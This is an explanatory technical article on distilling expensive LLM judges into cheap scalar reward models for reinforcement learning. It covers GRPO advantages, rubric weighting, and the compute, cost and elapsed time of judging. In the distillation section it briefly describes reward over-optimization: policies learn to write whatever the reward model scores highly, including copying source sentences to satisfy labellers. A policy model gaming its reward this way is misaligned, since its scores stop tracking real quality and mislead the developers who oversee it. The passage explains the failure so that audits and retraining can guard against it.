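# Distilling an expensive judge into a cheap reward model for reinforcement learning

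## Judges and scalar reward models in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model, called the policy during training, responds to a set of prompts. Each response receives a numerical reward, and training then updates the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. A short program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer, or for code that comes with unit tests, but no such program exists for medical advice or a legal brief. For tasks like these, developers often use a second language model to grade the response. This model, usually called a judge or "LLM-as-a-judge", reads the response, reasons about it and writes a verdict.

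Judges can apply almost any standard that someone can write down, but they are slow and expensive, and a training run requires a verdict on every response the policy produces. One solution is to train a much cheaper model to predict the judge's verdicts and use its predictions as rewards.

### One step of GRPO

Much of the work on judge-based rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps. At each step, the training program draws 64 prompts, and the policy writes 8 responses to each. A judge or other scorer gives each of these 512 responses a reward. The program then compares each response's reward with those of the other seven responses to the same prompt and adjusts the policy's weights accordingly. Over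 the whole run, the scorer scores 512,000 responses.

The comparison produces a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than its group. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, write it in the standard form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a group of four responses earns rewards of 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are approximately +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

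The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) carries the same advantage. In Lambert's presentation, the policy's weights move so as to increase

J = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − c, 1 + c)Aᵢ) − β·KL ]

where ρᵢ is the probability of the response under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Once a good response has become more than 1 + c times as likely as before, the clipped term stops rewarding further increases. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen copy of itself, and β sets the price of drifting.

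If a scorer adds 0.1 to every response in the group, the advantages do not change, so uniform generosity does no harm. Shrinking all the differences to a tenth of their size also changes almost nothing, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with them. This helps when a scorer has an odd scale, but it also means that a group whose scores differ only by noise changes the weights as much as a group with real differences in quality. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division. In the example above, it would give advantages of +0.35, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.35, and a group with a tenth of the spread would get advantages a tenth as large. Under either formula, a scorer mainly needs to rank responses to the same prompt correctly.

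Tied rewards are a separate problem. Chen and colleagues point out that if all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Judges are prone to such ties. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, asked language models to grade long responses one at a time and found that they frequently gave the same score to responses of different quality. The models did better when they saw all the candidates together and picked the best.

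### Two ways to produce a score

A scalar reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced or supplemented by a small linear layer called the head. The model reads the prompt and the response once. At the last token, the head turns the model's internal state into a single number. The model generates no text, so scoring a response takes about as much compute as reading it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call such models discriminative and judges generative.

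A judge receives the prompt, the response and some instructions, and generates an assessment that ends in a verdict. A program then extracts a number from the text. In the simplest version the judge rates the response from 1 to 10, and the program rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1. A more elaborate version gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, often written for that one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

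r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. Their default weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for a pitfall. They phrase pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the mistake earns the points.

A rubric for a medical question might have eight criteria: three essential, two important, two optional and one pitfall. Their weights add up to 3.0 + 1.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 5.8. A response that meets two essential criteria, both important ones and one optional one, and avoids the pitfall, scores 2.0 + 1.4 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 4.5. Its reward is 4.5 / 5.8, or about 0.78. Missing one essential criterion lowered the reward by 0.17, and missing one optional criterion lowered it by 0.05.

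The judge can check each criterion in a separate call, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues tried both. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, sampling 16 responses per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 questions from the health benchmark HealthBench. The policy scored 0.249 when the judge had no rubric, 0.298 when the judge checked each criterion separately, and 0.319 when the judge gave one grade for the whole rubric. A policy scored 0.316 when the judge compared each response with a reference answer instead of using a rubric. A language model had written the rubrics with those reference answers in view, so much of the gain from rubrics may come from the information in the answers rather than the checklist format.

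### Why developers pay for judges

The usual argument for judges is that they can reason before they grade. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this fairly directly in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* by training one 8-billion-parameter model to work in two modes. In the fast mode, it picks the better of two responses in its first token, while in the slow mode it reasons first. The table gives its accuracy on three collections of response pairs with known winners, alongside that of the strongest scalar model in their comparison. RewardBench is the oldest and easiest of the three. RM-Bench tests for subtle errors and susceptibility to style, and JudgeBench consists of difficult problems with objective answers.

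| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, verdict in the first token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Same model, reasoning first | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Reasoning improved the judge on all three benchmarks, by 4.4 to 7.9 points, but the scalar model still beat it on two of them. The scalar model had learned from about 20 million annotated comparisons and the judge from 20,000 training examples, so enough labels can apparently substitute for a good deal of reasoning. The fast mode also differs from a scalar reward model because it takes both responses as input at once. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes the training of a 26-billion-parameter judge, RM-Bench scores from pairwise comparison are therefore not directly comparable with those of scalar models.

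Judges can also apply a new standard without retraining if it is written in the prompt. A scalar model's standard is fixed in its weights, so changing it means collecting new labels and retraining. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, a field that general preference data hardly covers. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better response 86.85% of the time and GPT-5.5 83.66%, while the best scalar model reached 78.14%. When the prompt also contained a reference answer, Opus 4.7's accuracy rose to 91.81%.

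These legal results are weaker evidence for the benefit of reasoning than they appear. Opus 4.7 still scored 86.18% with its reasoning mode switched off. The best scalar model was again the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B, and it beat Qwen3-8B used as a judge, which scored 75.69% with reasoning and 76.60% without. The top judges' advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from their being far larger and more knowledgeable models. The benchmark's construction could also favour judges, because on tasks without a checkable answer, a proprietary language model made the initial ranking and a pair was kept only if a human annotator agreed with it.

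Judges lose their overall lead on long responses. A scalar model with 3 billion parameters scored highest in *Long-form RewardBench*, at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. These judges date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and the best scalar model 78.7%, though no other judge in the published ranking scored above 81%.

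Lambert concludes that judges tend to trail scalar models on reward-model benchmarks, which is a fair reading of the figures for routine comparisons. Judges are worth the extra expense mainly when grading requires reasoning, or knowledge or criteria that the scalar model's training data lacked. It is less certain how much of that benefit reaches the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may not reflect a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning, where the responses come from a single changing policy.

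### Distillation and its precedents

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the judge and the student is a scalar reward model. The judge scores a sample of responses, and the student learns to give them the same scores, or at least rank them in the same order, from the prompt and response alone, without writing out any reasoning. The hope is that predicting the judge's score takes far less computation than reasoning through a verdict, at least for responses similar to those in the sample. Liu and colleagues find that scalar models in particular often lose accuracy on unfamiliar material.

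The idea is older than language-model judges. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered an agent whose true reward is too expensive to measure every time. They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes but must still do well on all of them. One of their suggestions was to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates for the unlabelled episodes.

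In the first practical systems, the expensive judge was a person. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to train agents in simulated environments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Labellers chose the best of four responses, and a reward model with a linear head learned to predict their choice. The summarization runs used about 60,000 human labels and lasted 2 million episodes.

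One experiment by Ziegler and colleagues comes very close to distilling a judge. To test their method under controlled conditions, they replaced the human with an automatic classifier that rated how positive a text was. They trained one policy directly on the classifier and another on a reward model trained on a limited number of the classifier's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy trained on the reward model did nearly as well as the one trained directly on the classifier.

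Their summarization experiments showed two limits of this substitute. A reward model trained only on the original model's summaries became unreliable once the policy had changed, so the researchers kept collecting labels on the current policy's summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. On one of the two datasets, human labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained without fresh labels 71% of the time. On simpler style tasks, fresh labels made no difference. Retraining also could not correct faults in the labels. The summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

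Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a language model in place of human labellers. As Lambert describes the method, a model reads two responses together with principles from a written "constitution" and selects the response that fits them better. Its choices are used to train a preference model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human labels. The motive was partly cost. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of a model label at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. A student model can average out random noise if it sees enough examples, but it will learn a consistent bias.

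A language model costs less than a human labeller, but it becomes expensive when it has to reason about every response in a run, perhaps once for each criterion in a rubric. Distillation again substitutes a cheaper model. Before training starts, the judge grades a sample of responses, and the scalar model learns from those grades. In the invented run, the scalar model then scores all 512 responses at every step, while the judge periodically grades a small number of new ones. Some of the new grades are used for a refresh, which retrains the scalar model on what the policy is writing now. Others are used for an audit, which checks whether the policy is still improving by the judge's standard and supplies no reward. Both are necessary because the policy learns to write whatever the scalar model scores highly, including responses that the judge would mark down. If this continues long enough,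 the scalar model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, a failure known as over-optimization.

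## Counting what a judge costs in a training run

The cost of grading a whole run with a judge is the product of six numbers:

cost = steps × prompts per step × responses per prompt × criteria × gradings × cost per call

Liu and colleagues give a shorter formula that covers any reward model: iterations × prompts × responses × the cost of one score. The longer formula's two extra factors matter when one score takes several calls. "Criteria" is the number of rubric criteria the judge checks in separate calls, and "gradings" is the number of times it grades each one. Doubling any of the six factors doubles the total cost.

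### The number of calls

The invented run produces 512,000 responses, and the judge checks each response against 8 rubric criteria, using one call per criterion. That takes 4,096,000 calls, or 4,096 per step. Published setups need similar numbers of calls. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues typically have 7 to 20 criteria, and their policy writes 16 responses per prompt, so checking each criterion separately takes 112 to 320 calls each time a prompt comes up. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses one call per criterion, and each call returns a yes-or-no verdict with a short justification.

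Putting the whole rubric into one call instead reduces the invented run to 512,000 calls. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) does this with rubrics of 5 to 10 criteria. The judge receives the criteria as a numbered list and returns a score for each, and a program adds up the scores.

The case for separate calls is that a judge grading several qualities together may let its impression of one affect its verdict on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric grading, make separate calls the default for this reason. There is also a statistical argument, which Bhattarai and colleagues set out. Suppose the judge's error on each criterion is random, independent of its other errors, and has variance τ². The variance of the error in the total reward is then

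τ² × Σwⱼ² / (Σwⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. For the medical rubric in the previous section, the weights add up to 5.8 and their squares to 4.8, so the reward has 4.8 / 33.64, or about a seventh, of the error variance of a single criterion. Errors that the criteria share do not average out in this way, and criteria graded in the same call seem more likely to share them.

It is unclear whether separate verdicts are worth eight times as many calls. In a comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, the policy trained on one overall grade did slightly better than the one trained on separate verdicts.

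Averaging three independent gradings cuts the random error variance to a third, but it triples the cost and does not reduce consistent bias. Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated grading on 80 chatbot responses with six criteria each, using panels of three or five copies of the same judge. The panels raised the share of Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts that exactly matched the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points, and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of these differences, but the results give little reason to triple the cost. The invented run uses one grading per criterion.

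So far each call has graded one response, which is known as pointwise grading. A judge can also compare responses in pairs, and a program can then score each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. A group of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair in the invented run's groups of 8 takes 28 calls per group instead of 8. Groups of 16 need 120 calls, and groups of 32 need 496. Some judges favour whichever response comes first, and judging every pair in both orders to check for this doubles the number of calls.

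Comparing every pair once over the whole invented run would take 1,792,000 calls, even if each call covered the full rubric, and each call would include two responses. Pairwise comparison might distinguish responses better, since judges often give tied scores to long responses graded one at a time. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues recommend pointwise scalar models, partly because a program can reuse and normalize their scores.

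### What one call consumes

A language model can process all its input tokens in parallel because they are available at the start, but it has to generate its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A scalar reward model only has to process input, while a judge also has to generate output.

A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only the parameters in use. It leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text but is modest at a few thousand tokens.

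Take a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and a scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads 2,000:

judge: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 3,000 = 4.8 × 10¹³ operations

scalar model: 2 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × 2,000 = 6.8 × 10¹² operations

The judge does about seven times as much arithmetic per call. Most of the gap comes from its size, since it has 4.7 times as many parameters and processes only 1.5 times as many tokens. If each response takes eight calls, the gap grows to about 56 times.

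The gap in time can be much larger, because writing uses a graphics processor (GPU) inefficiently. The GPU has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory for each token it writes, so writing 1,000 tokens means fetching them 1,000 times. When it reads 2,000 tokens, it can fetch the weights once and apply them to every token.

Suppose a GPU performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations and moves 2 × 10¹² bytes per second, roughly the specification of Nvidia's A100. At two bytes per parameter, the judge's weights occupy 16 billion bytes, so fetching them takes 8 milliseconds. Reading the 2,000 tokens takes about 0.1 seconds, and writing the 1,000 tokens takes about 8 seconds. The scalar model needs about 0.02 seconds in total. For a single response on an otherwise idle GPU, the judge is therefore about 350 times slower than the scalar model.

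Batching recovers most of this loss. If the GPU grades many responses at once, it can write one token for each of them every time it fetches the weights. With about 150 responses in progress, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, and the GPU's time per response falls to about 0.16 seconds, which is again about seven times the scalar model's. Real systems are less efficient than this because each response in progress also takes up memory. Batching also doesn't make any single verdict finish sooner. Each one still takes at least 8 seconds to write, and GRPO cannot compute a group's advantages until it has all the group's rewards.

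Published comparisons vary just as widely. Liu and colleagues collected the following figures from other studies, named here by the model or method involved.

| Comparison | Scalar model | Judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Reward Model, public data | 18.7 s per 1,000 samples | 92.5 s per 1,000 samples | 4.95 |
| Structural Reward Model, industrial data | 21.3 s per 1,000 samples | 106.1 s per 1,000 samples | 4.98 |
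| Flexible Principles | under 0.1 s per task | over 10 s per task | over 100 |
| CAMEL and RM-R1, on RewardBench | 1 output token | about 900 output tokens | about 900 |
| CAMEL and RM-R1, on RM-Bench | 1 output token | about 1,100 output tokens | about 1,100 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that judges are about five times slower in relatively controlled settings, and much slower when they reason at length. The last two rows count only the tokens a model writes, not those it reads. If two models of the same size each read 2,000 tokens, and one writes 900 tokens while the other writes one, the model that writes 900 does only about 45% more arithmetic. On the GPU described above, it would still take about 60 times as long on a single response. The ratio of 900 therefore overstates the difference in waiting time, and overstates the difference in computation far more.

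Because generating text is slow, the length of a judge's reasoning can affect its running time more than the number of models it uses. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a grader built from two 8-billion-parameter models, one of which writes a short rubric for the other to apply. It processed 100 prompts in 131 seconds. RRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons at length, took 203 seconds, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took between 171 and 382 seconds.

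### The bill

In the invented run, the developer pays a provider $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs $0.002 + $0.005 = $0.007. The eight calls for a response cost $0.056, and the run costs

1,000 × 64 × 8 × 8 × 1 × $0.007 = $28,672

or about $28.67 per step. Writing accounts for $20,480 of the total and reading for $8,192. A large part of the reading is repetition, since all eight calls for a response have to read the same prompt and response.

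Scoring all eight criteria in one call, with the same number of tokens per call, cuts the bill to an eighth, or $3,584. This assumes the judge covers all eight in the 1,000 tokens it previously used for one. If it still used 1,000 tokens for each criterion, it would generate 8,000 tokens per response, and the cost would be $0.042 per response and $21,504 for the run. Most of the saving therefore comes from generating fewer tokens, and the rest comes from not processing the same input eight times. The next section covers ways to reduce the bill further while keeping the judge in the loop.

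Real bills can be far lower. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. Gemini-3-Flash judged the responses against an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt, for about $12 in total. Grading each of the 12,800 responses therefore cost a little under a tenth of a cent. If the run followed the framework's default of one call per criterion, it made about 95,000 calls at roughly $0.000126 each.

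The invented run's bill is about 2,400 times larger. That run has 40 times as many responses and slightly more criteria, and each call costs about 56 times as much. Part of the difference in price per call is probably because the real run's judge wrote less, since in the framework's benchmark tests the judge gave only one or two sentences of explanation with each verdict. But if the invented judge wrote 50 tokens per call instead of 1,000, each call would still cost $0.00225, about 18 times the estimate for the real run. The real run must also have had lower token prices or shorter inputs. At its estimated price per call, the invented run's 4,096,000 calls would cost about $516.

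A long run with an expensive, verbose judge can therefore cost $28,672 in judging, but many runs will cost much less. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. In a separate test, Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to grade three research systems on 65 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much as Gemini-3-Flash, and both judges ranked the systems in the same order.

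Failed calls can add to the bill, because a program that cannot extract a verdict from the judge's text may have to repeat the call. The alternative is to do without a verdict, and Bhattarai and colleagues give the response a reward of zero in that case. With a reliable judge, the extra cost may be negligible. In one count in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), all 11,712 completed requests returned a readable verdict and no criterion needed a second attempt.

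### Money, judge time and elapsed time

A judge's share of a training run can look large or small depending on whether the developer measures money, judge time or elapsed time. Money is what the provider charges, or what it costs to run the judge on one's own hardware. Judge time is the total duration of all the calls to the judge. Elapsed time is how long the developer waits for the run to finish. Running calls in parallel shortens elapsed time without reducing judge time, and a provider that charges by the token charges the same amount either way.

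If the training program waits for all the responses before grading them, and then for all the grades before updating the policy, the elapsed time of a step is roughly

rest of the step + (number of calls × seconds per call) / calls running at once

Suppose each call in the invented run takes 10 seconds, and the rest of a step, mainly generating responses and updating the weights, takes 300 seconds. The 4,096 calls in one step add up to 40,960 seconds of judge time, more than 11 hours. If the provider handles 512 calls at once, they finish in 80 seconds and the whole step takes 380 seconds. A 1.7-billion-parameter scalar model on the GPU described above could score the step's 512 responses in about 12 seconds, which would bring the step to 312 seconds. Replacing the judge would therefore shorten the step by only about 18%, even though it would cut the scoring time summed over all calls by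 a factor of about 3,400.

If only 32 calls could run at once, the same judge would take 1,280 seconds and the whole step would take 1,580 seconds. Replacing the judge would then cut the step to about a fifth of that time. The judge costs $28.67 per step in both cases.

Judging can also account for most of a step's cost while taking little of its time. If the policy trains on eight GPUs rented at an assumed $2 an hour each, a 380-second step costs $1.69 in hardware. Judging then takes 21% of the step's time and makes up 94% of the combined cost of hardware and judging.

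A large saving in judge time is weak evidence of a faster run. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that wrote out its verdicts accumulated 10.5 times as much judge time as a scorer that wrote nothing. Because calls could overlap, the elapsed times may have differed by much less.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, measured elapsed time directly. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia A800 GPUs, with a batch size of 128, 8 responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. As a baseline, they gave the responses random rewards, which take almost no time to produce. Their method scores responses with ordinary code that looks for keywords and checks formatting.

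| Source of the reward | Seconds per step | Increase over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 121.56 | none |
| Keyword and formatting checks | 122.42 | 0.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with a rubric | 128.92 | 6.05% |
| Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters | 131.62 | 8.28% |

The judge added less time than the scalar model, even though it had to write its verdicts. This is probably because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, ran on its provider's hardware, while the scalar model shared the training hardware and was larger than the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that even a small reward model takes up GPU memory and can slow training. Some of the scalar model's extra ten seconds may also have gone into generation, since Jiang and colleagues found that it persistently favoured longer responses, which take longer to write.

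These timings do not include the judge's fees. One pass over the 10,000 training prompts, with 8 responses each, produced 80,000 responses. At the prices Jiang and colleagues quote for GPT-4o-mini, $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, a call with the invented run's token counts would cost $0.0009. Judging each response once would therefore cost $72. That is a small sum, but the scalar model would incur no such fee, so it could be cheaper even in a setup where it is slower.

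In contrast, Bhattarai and colleagues report that judge calls dominated the elapsed time of their training run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, which required 2,048 judge calls per step. They give no timings, so the judge's exact share is unknown, but their setup makes the claim plausible. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had to read a source passage of up to 50,000 characters in addition to the response and the rubric. Thirty-two workers sent it requests in batches of four, so it could evaluate at most 128 responses at once, and each step needed at least 16 rounds of judging even though each call covered the whole rubric.

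*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* breaks down the time per training step, which Bhattarai and colleagues do not. In its standard GRPO run on medical prompts, the median step took 2,274 seconds. Judging took a median of 1,451 seconds, generating responses took 460, and updating the policy took 107. Judging therefore took up about 64% of the step, and removing it would have made the step roughly 2.8 times faster. Both figures are approximate because they compare medians of separate stages, and because step times varied widely, from 1,136 seconds at the 10th percentile to 3,603 at the 90th.

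Judging can therefore take 6% of a step in one run and 64% in another. The share depends on how many calls a step needs, how long each takes, how many can run at once and how long everything else takes. The $12 bill is consistent with both shares because it measures money rather than time and covers few responses. If a developer's provider accepts hundreds of calls at once, a distilled reward model will probably save mostly money, and it might slow the run somewhat if it has to share the training GPUs. If judging capacity is scarce, it can also make the run several times shorter.

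## Cheaper ways to use a judge, and when distilling pays

A developer can cut an expensive judge's cost or delay in several ways while keeping it in the training loop, and the easiest requires only a new prompt. A cheaper judge also weakens the case for distillation, because a run then has to be longer before distilling saves money.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest option is to put the whole rubric in one call, which cuts the invented run's bill to $3,584 at best. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) used one call per response in all its experiments with judges, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by doing this.

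A developer can also keep the separate calls but have the judge return only a score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, shows the judge one criterion at a time and tells it to return only a whole number from 0 to 4. If the invented judge wrote 10 tokens per call instead of 1,000, a call would cost $0.00205 and the run about $8,400. The judge would then have to grade without written reasoning, which lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 7.9 points in the tests by Wu and colleagues. If it reasoned at length before returning the number, most of the saving would disappear, because providers charge for that text too.

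### Judging before the policy has finished

The training program can also start the judge before the agent finishes its task. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An agent takes many actions to finish a task, and the GPUs running it are idle while the computer carries out each one. A judge that waits for the last action adds its whole running time to the end of the task.

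SeekJudge splits the grading into parts so that some of it can run in these gaps. After each action, one part records what changed on the screen and another records which button or field the agent hit. Neither depends on what happens later. When the agent has finished, a third part reads the resulting timeline and queries a fourth about individual screenshots, for up to eight rounds, before it gives a verdict.

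Wan and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with and without the early start. Averaged over three groups of tasks, the early start cut the overhead per round of interaction, meaning the time taken by neither the policy nor the computer, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. The total time per round fell by 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. Overhead fell most on browser tasks, from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds.

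The judge does the same work either way, so the verdicts and the cost should stay the same. For ordinary text responses, the equivalent is grading each response as soon as the policy finishes it, without waiting for the rest of the batch. In the invented run, judging takes 80 seconds of a 380-second step with 512 calls running at once, so this could save at most 80 seconds per step.

### Comparing with fixed responses

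A judge that compares responses in pairs needs less computation if it makes fewer comparisons. According to *IRPM* (2026), a knockout tournament among n responses reduces the growth in comparisons from n² to roughly n log n, and comparing every response with a single reference response reduces it to n. However, *GenSelect* (2025) points out that tournaments add delay, because each round has to wait for the winners of the previous one.

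Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compare each response with a small set of fixed responses, called anchors, which a frozen reference model writes before training begins. A response's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of several rewards, including this one, and measured total training time and the policy's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2.

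| Source of the reward | Training hours | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Judge's probability of preferring the response to one reference | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Judge compares all pairs | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Judge compares with anchors | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Anchors, with eight votes per comparison | 11.8 | 41.3 |

The anchors did better than all pairs in less time, even though they needed more comparisons. The main experiments compared 8 responses per prompt with 8 anchors, which takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of 8 responses takes 28. For n responses, anchors save calls only when there are fewer than (n − 1)/2 of them, so a group of 8 would need three or fewer. A group of 32 with 8 anchors would need 256 comparisons instead of 496. Wang and colleagues credit the shorter training time to preparing the anchors in advance, which took about an hour on 16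 GPUs. That does not explain how 64 comparisons could take less time than 28, and a developer who paid by the call would have paid more than twice as much to use the anchors.

With three anchors, a response could earn only four different rewards, so many responses in a group of eight would tie. Anchors written before training might also become too easy as the policy improves, and once every response in a group beats all of them, the policy learns nothing from that group. Wang and colleagues still favour fixed anchors, because anchors drawn from the current policy would improve along with it and the standard would keep changing. In their tests, 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 were no better or slightly worse.

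### Training a smaller judge

Another option, which takes more work, is to have a strong judge grade a sample of responses and then train a smaller language model to write similar assessments. The smaller model is still a judge, but each token costs less.

The Chinese company StepFun did this for an agent that writes long research reports. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), grading one report against its full rubric with a large model would have taken dozens of calls, which was too slow and expensive. The developers had a strong model score reports and explain its scores. They trained a smaller judge to imitate the scores and explanations, then used reinforcement learning to make its format and scoring more consistent. They justified using a weaker judge on the grounds that agreement with human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the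 judge.

They also simplified the strong model's verdicts, which originally rated each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on partial satisfaction. The developers therefore gave credit for a desirable criterion only if the report fully satisfied it, and counted even a partial instance of an undesirable one as a fault.

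SeekJudge gives a better idea of the savings. Its four parts all run on one 9-billion-parameter model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash. On a benchmark of 278 computer tasks, its verdicts scored 74.2 on F1, which reflects both missed successes and false ones, while a pair of large models running the same procedure scored 74.9. Wan and colleagues price such a small model at $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written. At those prices, each call in the invented run would cost $0.00028, and all 4,096,000 calls would cost about $1,147, not counting the cost of training the small judge.

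A small judge may not need to reason in writing either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used 4-billion-parameter judges to reward policies of the same size. With judges trained for the task, the policy rewarded by an answer-only judge peaked at 961 on the experiment's reference rating, an Elo scale like the one in chess. The policy rewarded by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The answer-only judge did need the training, because without it the policy peaked at 476.

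If a judge has to be small, a scalar model may work as well and cost less. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found scalar models more accurate than judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. But at 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that a judge ranked responses much better than a scalar model trained on the same preferences. The judge had also learned from written explanations of those preferences, so its advantage may not come only from the type of model.

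### Training on the rubric without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues remove the judge from training. A model's responses satisfy much more of a rubric when the rubric is included in its input. On medical questions, Qwen-2.5-7B satisfied 33% of the rubric, weighted by importance, when given only the prompt, and 78% when also given the rubric. Their method, rubric-guided self-distillation (RGSD), trains the model to respond to the prompt alone more as it would if also given the rubric.

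RGSD makes two copies of the model. The student sees only the prompt, and training updates its weights. The teacher sees the prompt and the rubric, and its weights stay fixed. The student writes one response, and the teacher then reads it token by token and computes, at each position, the probability it would give to every possible next token. Training reduces

loss = average over positions t of D(student's probabilities at t, teacher's probabilities at t)

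where D is a capped form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the rubric requires advice to call an ambulance, for example, the teacher gives a higher probability to the words that begin this advice, and the student learns to do the same. GRPO applies one advantage to the entire response, whereas RGSD supplies a separate target at every token.

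Rezaei and colleagues compared the two methods on four Qwen models, training each on medical and on scientific prompts. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. Over five passes through the data, it made about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the scientific ones. At the invented run's price of $0.007 per call, those calls would cost about $7,000 and $11,100. RGSD used one response per prompt on each pass and no judge calls.

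A stronger judge, GPT-5.4, graded the resulting policies. RGSD improved the models by an average of 6.1 percentage points on the two medical benchmarks and 4.9 on the two scientific ones, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons on the older Qwen-2.5 models, mostly by about a point or less, while RGSD won seven of the eight on the Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer. Most results come from single runs, and Rezaei and colleagues treat differences of under a point as ties.

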